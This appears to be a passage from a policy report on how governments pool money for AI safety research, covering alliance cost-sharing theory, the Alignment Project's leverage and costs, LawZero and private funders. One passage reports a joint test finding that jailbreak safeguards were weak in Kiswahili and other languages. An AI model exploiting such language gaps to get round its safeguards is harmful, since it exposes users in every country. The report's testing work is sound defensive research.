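Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser described this pattern in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). They argued that the larger members of an alliance pay a disproportionate share because they value the common defence most, and that their spending leaves smaller allies little reason to add more. In NATO's figures for 1964, they found that members with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence.

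Sharing the whole cost in proportion to the benefits would fail in this example, because the medium country would gain more by staying out. It would pay £1.5 million towards the five projects and end up £3.3 million ahead. The three countries could instead share only the cost of D and E. The large country would pay £1 million more, the medium one £0.6 million more and the small one £0.4 million more, and all three would be better off than before. The large country should agree to this even though it would be paying 80% of the total for half the benefit.

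This is a reason for a lead government not to insist on equal or even proportional payments. It should ask its partners to help pay for work that it wouldn't fund alone.

The theory fits the UK and Canada fairly well. The UK plans to give its institute about 11 times as much a year as Canada's gets, although the UK's economy is less than twice as large. The theory doesn't fit the United States, which has the Network's largest economy but gives its institute no more than $10 million. American philanthropy may be part of the reason. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, so the American government can leave much of the work to private donors.

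### Does one good result do the job?

Olson and Zeckhauser's theory is about goods for which every contribution adds to the total. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer described public goods that work differently. If landowners on a low island each build part of the sea wall, the island is only as well protected as the lowest part. If several anti-missile batteries fire at one incoming missile, a single hit is enough. How a joint fund should spend its money therefore depends on whether its subject needs the most total effort, the best single effort, or a decent effort from everybody.

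*Alignment research* depends mainly on the most successful project. One method that reliably works would be worth more than 60 that almost do, and other countries could copy it. But nobody knows beforehand which project will succeed, so having more projects helps too. If each had an independent 2% chance of a breakthrough, four projects would have about an 8% chance of at least one, and 60 would have about a 70% chance. The 2% is an assumption, and projects that share a mistaken idea will fail together. A small funder should therefore back an excellent team wherever it works, or an approach that nobody else is trying.

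*Testing* a model's safeguards in one country's language can protect other countries too. In the Network's second joint test, safeguards against jailbreaks were especially weak in Kiswahili and two other languages. A criminal in London can use a translation program to write in Kiswahili, so this weakness endangers Britain as well as Kenya. The UK could reasonably pay for Kenyan testers out of self-interest. For tests that don't depend on language, such as most hacking exercises, one institute with good access to the models can do the work for all.

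Pooling helps some parts of *synthetic-content detection* more than others. The best detector can be copied like any other software, but it needs examples of speech and faces from many countries, so each country's contribution helps. Watermarks depend on the weakest participant, because a forger can choose an AI model that doesn't add one. Several governments could pay for an excellent watermark and get little from it unless the companies that make the models adopt it.

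### Why a leverage figure misleads

Funders like to report *leverage*, the amount of other people's money that goes with each pound of their own. By February 2026 the Alignment Project had £27 million, of which Canada's promised share was roughly £0.55 million. A Canadian official could claim that each dollar had secured a project worth 49 dollars.

The AI Security Institute names 15 partners, so 16 organisations, including the institute, could each take credit for the whole £27 million, and their claims would add up to £432 million.

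The ratio also implies that Canada's payment caused the others. Canada announced its C$1 million on the day the call opened, after the UK institute and the other first backers had made their commitments, so most of their money would have been there without Canada.

An accurate leverage figure counts only the money that others spent because of the contribution. The percentages in this example are assumptions chosen to show the method.

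| Source of the money | Amount | Assumed share that the joint fund brought in | Additional money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backers at launch | £15.0m | 20% | £3.0m |
| OpenAI | £5.6m | 50% | £2.8m |
| Other money added by February 2026 | £6.4m | 50% | £3.2m |
| Total | £27.0m | | £9.0m |

On these assumptions, the joint fund added £9 million to what its backers would otherwise have spent on alignment. Canada's leverage was about 0.8 to 1 if its participation accounted for 5% of that increase, and 3.3 to 1 if it accounted for 20%, both far below 49 to 1.

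#### Estimating the additional part

An evaluator can replace the assumed percentages with evidence:

1. *Find out what each funder spent on the subject before.* Two or three years of figures are better than one, because a single large grant can distort a year.
2. *Date the decisions.* If a ministry had approved the money before anyone proposed a joint fund, the fund didn't bring it in. Budget papers and letters between the partners should show the order.
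3. *Compare funders that joined with similar ones that didn't.* Suppose spending on alignment rose from £2 million to £5 million among those that joined and from £2 million to £4 million among the others. The best estimate of the additional money is £1 million, because the rest of the rise would probably have happened anyway.
4. *Follow the teams that narrowly lost.* If 20 of the Alignment Project's 41 losing finalists found other money for the same work within a year, then perhaps half of the winners could have done so too. The true share is probably higher, since the winners had the stronger proposals.
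5. *Check what the money replaced.* Money moved from another safety topic, as CIFAR's may have been, is additional for alignment but not for AI safety as a whole.

The result should be a range, because donors rarely know what they would have done otherwise, and those who want credit for a partnership have a reason to exaggerate its effect.

More recently, on 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million for its Scientist AI system, according to LawZero (2026). Gowling WLG gives the split as C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany. But Canada had already decided to support LawZero in some way when the organisation could not yet say how much it wanted, as The Logic reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*. So at least some of the Canadian money would probably have come without Germany.

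The German half looks more like the result of working together. In February, the two countries had signed a declaration that named LawZero's work as a possible subject for cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). It seems unlikely that Germany would have spent €100 million on a Montreal non-profit without such a partnership, though it might have spent the money on AI safety at home.

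### Does the money go to the best work?

A panel's ranking is the most direct evidence. An evaluator can list the 101 full applications to the Alignment Project in the panel's order, mark the 60 that won, and count the winners that ranked below an unsuccessful project. If there were ten, at the programme's mean grant, £4.5 million went to proposals the panel thought weaker. There could also be none. The public announcements don't include the ranking, but every funder in a joint call should be able to see it.

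If a funder's rules allow it to support only its own country's researchers, as CIFAR's earmark did, the evaluator should look at those grants separately. A lower-ranked Canadian project may have been good value for Canada if it trained people the country needed, but funding it would still count against the claim that pooling sends money to the best work.

A ranking can only compare the proposals that reached the panel, and it can't show whether 60 modest projects were a better use of £27 million than two or three large ones. Resolution, a non-profit, argues for larger efforts in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. It wants many strong researchers working closely together with plenty of computing power, because it thinks AI developers learn faster than scattered academic teams. It also expects valuable research to continue in universities and small non-profits, so it presents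 the two approaches as complementary.

A joint call could help governments find the few teams that deserve much more funding. LawZero won an Alignment Project grant of no more than £1 million about seven months before Canada and Germany promised it roughly £165 million. Nothing suggests that the two governments relied on the review for that grant. But they could have asked the UK institute's specialists and the panel, who had already read a proposal from LawZero, for an independent opinion of its research.

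The LawZero announcement doesn't mention a competition, so outsiders can't tell which alternatives the governments considered. The governments may have chosen well, but a grant to a single organisation needs more checking than a share in 60 projects, because no other team can make up for a failure. Paying the grant in stages, with an outside scientific review before each payment, would limit the loss.

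### Do shared costs outweigh the cost of coordination?

Some costs of a funding call hardly change with its size. A funder needs a grant agreement, an application portal and a panel whether it is awarding £1 million or £10 million. These fixed costs take up a larger share of a small funder's budget, so small funders have the most to gain from sharing them.

Suppose a small funder has £1 million and can either run its own call or join a larger one. All the figures in this table are assumptions.

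| Cost to the small funder | Own call | Joint call |
|---|---|---|
| Legal terms, portal and publicity | £70,000 | £10,000 |
| Reviewers and panel | £50,000 | £10,000 |
| Paying and checking the grants | £30,000 | £30,000 |
| Negotiating, meeting and reporting to partners | £0 | £40,000 |
| Total | £150,000 | £90,000 |
| Left for research | £850,000 | £910,000 |

Joining saves £60,000, about two-thirds of one of Canada's grants. The saving disappears if dealing with the partners costs £100,000 instead of £40,000, which could easily happen if the lawyers disagree about who owns the results.

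With a budget of only £500,000, the funder would spend £150,000 (30%) on running costs in its own call, or 18% in the joint one. For a funder with £10 million, £150,000 is only 1.5%, so saving on administration is a poor reason for it to join a joint call.

A funder that already has a grant programme should leave out the costs it has already paid. If its existing portal and legal terms reduce the top line from £70,000 to £10,000, its own call costs £90,000, the same as the joint one. Canada, which already had the Catalyst grants, was probably in roughly this position.

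The total saving also depends on the host's costs. If including the small funder costs the host £40,000 more than that funder pays towards the call, the two governments together save only £20,000. Adding partners also increases the number of agreements needed. Ten funders need 45 agreements if each negotiates with all the others, but only nine if one of them leads and the rest each sign with it.

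Pooling also saves researchers time, which rarely appears in a funder's accounts. If each of the Alignment Project's 800 short applications took two days and each of the 101 full ones took ten, applicants spent about 2,600 working days in total, or some 12 years of one person's work. Applying to three national programmes instead might have taken the same teams two or three times as long.

Joint calls can be slow, though. The Alignment Project's call took almost seven months, while Resolution and Coefficient Giving went from a first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks. Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who is to set it up. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it.

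Governments shouldn't copy all of that. An open competition gives unknown researchers a chance and makes favouritism harder, and both justify some delay when the money is public. But a joint fund could keep a small reserve for urgent work and let two of its funders approve a grant from it without waiting for the others.

### Is the total large enough?

The published totals cover different periods and purposes, so they show only rough differences in scale. Currency conversions use exchange rates from July 2025 and October 2026.

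| Money | Published amount | US$ million | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco pledge | More than $11m | 11 | Mostly one year |
| Alignment Project | £27m | 36 | Projects of up to about two years |
| Canadian institute | C$50m | 37 | Five years |
| UK institute | £60m | 80 | Each year from 2026/27 |
| Resolution | Up to $160m | 160 | Not stated |
| LawZero, from Canada and Germany | Up to C$300m | 220 | Not stated |
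| Coefficient Giving's AI safety work | Over $1bn | More than 1,000 | Expected commitments in 2026 |

Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project, and the people it supports include the project's former organisers. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) dates the announcement to the second week of July.

Both sides confirm the $160 million total, but Resolution says that $108 million is the base and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. The base alone is three times the Alignment Project's total. Resolution will spend what it describes as a small part of the money on alignment research by others, so it will soon be funding the same field.

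In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, nearly ten times what all the Alignment Project's backers had raised. This matters for governments that join a fund to increase the world's total spending on alignment, because one donor can outspend them in a month.

AI developers' own spending would be another useful comparison, but reliable figures are hard to find. When OpenAI announced its $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, it said it invests heavily in alignment and safety research but did not say how much. Resolution hopes its $160 million will bring rigorous alignment research closer to an equal footing with the leading companies, which suggests it thinks they spend a good deal more.

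Nobody knows how hard alignment will be, so there is no agreed total to compare a fund with. Whether a fund is large enough therefore depends on its purpose. For example, the £27 million was enough for 60 university-sized projects, but it wouldn't have paid for one Resolution.

Money may not be the main shortage either. Coefficient Giving sees more promising projects than people to work on them, and considers its own staff time the main limit on its grants. If so, part of another £10 million of government money could go to higher pay for researchers already in the field. Resolution plans to pay well above academic and non-profit rates, and a university team with a one-year grant will struggle to compete.

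A small government could get more for its money by bringing new people into the field. The Alignment Project did this by paying economists, statisticians and a particle physicist to work on alignment. Funding PhD places and five-year university posts would also bring in new people, though few short grants can cover either.

Besides adding to the total, public money can make the field less dependent on one donor. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder at the start, and it also supports LawZero. Relying so heavily on one donor leaves the field vulnerable to that donor's mistakes or a change of mind. A government fund with its own reviewers could support good work that Coefficient Giving has turned down.

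### A larger fund among middle powers

Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) sets out the case for countries other than the United States and China doing much more together on AI. It calls these countries *middle powers*, such as the UK, France, Germany, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The foundation expects the US or China to build the most powerful systems, but thinks that middle powers have skilled people, capable governments and important parts of the chip industry, and that they could serve as independent testers or as neutral parties who check that others are keeping an agreement.

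Astralis is offering about $10 million for work on what these countries should do. The money is private, and most of the grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million, so they may produce a plan for a larger government fund but couldn't pay for the fund itself. No government seems to have published a plan with costs.

The sums would not have to be enormous. If eight governments each paid £5 million a year, they would have £40 million a year, one and a half times what the Alignment Project raised for its first round. The researchers they funded would depend less on American companies and donors. An AI company would also find it harder to ignore eight countries than one if they asked for access to its models for those researchers.

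£5 million is almost all of the Canadian institute's average yearly budget. Ministers would have to find the money elsewhere, as they did for LawZero. If the institutes had to pay, the plan would either fail or shrink to the size of the existing funds.

#### The case for spending at home

The ministers who announced the LawZero money emphasized national benefits. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said it would strengthen the country's AI capacity, and Mélanie Joly, the industry minister, mentioned jobs. Their German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, spoke of technological sovereignty. LawZero will set up its computing in Canada with two Canadian companies and open an office in Berlin, so each government can show a domestic benefit.

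Countries also have practical reasons to fund research at home. A country with no alignment researchers of its own will struggle to judge or use other people's results. Some needs are also local and urgent. On 3 December 2026, days after an attack on federal systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations, Solomon announced C$2 million for the Canadian institute's research on cyber defence, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). That is twice what Canada promised the Alignment Project, and waiting for a joint call would have made little sense.

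Benefits at home can also help solve the problem that Olson and Zeckhauser described, because a government that gets jobs and trained people as well as a share in the results has more reason to pay. The LawZero deal, by far the largest joint funding of AI safety research described here, benefits both contributors at home.

When governments pool funding, politics partly decides where the work happens. If six more countries joined LawZero and each wanted an office, its researchers would be spread over eight cities and lose the advantage of being one large team. Partners can avoid this by sharing out things that don't need to be together. One country can host the computers and another the PhD places, while the main team stays where it works best.

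It would make sense for most small institutes to spend the larger part of their research budget at home and join a common fund for a specific purpose that no member would pay for alone. Good candidates are tests in many languages, since every member's safety depends on the language in which safeguards are weakest, and a large computing facility for researchers outside the AI companies.

#### Has any new joint money followed?

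Canada had a chance to propose a fund on 18 September 2026, when Solomon convened a meeting on AI safety with ministers from "like-minded" countries, according to the Cabinet Office. He described them as G20 ministers in *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, a Canadian Press report carried by Narcity. Neither account mentions any money. The LawZero funding was public before the meeting, so it wasn't a result of it.

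The diplomacy since then has mostly been about rules and institutions. On 21 September, 22 political leaders backed a call for mandatory testing of advanced models and asked the UN's members to explore a new international body. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that they also wanted countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted testing. That would cost money, but the article mentions no fund. Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the president of the European Commission signed, while Britain, France and the United States were not listed. A fund built around the signatories would start without the UK institute, which has the most experience of running one.

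When asked the same week whether Canada was leading these efforts, Solomon pointed to Canadian legislation and the C$150 million for LawZero (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Canada has also proposed a "technology stability board" to test models before their release. It would be modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. On 3 December Solomon urgently called for the new board but did not confirm that it would go ahead.

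Leaders made another statement on 9 November. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) reaffirms a "shared interest and common responsibility" in building safe AI. It's unclear whether any research money will follow. By early December, the September meeting had led to no traceable joint fund.

The next obvious opportunity is the UK's G20 presidency in 2027, which Andy Burnham has promised to build around AI. If governments want to announce a fund during it, they'll first need to agree on the fund's purpose, its host and the size of each contribution.
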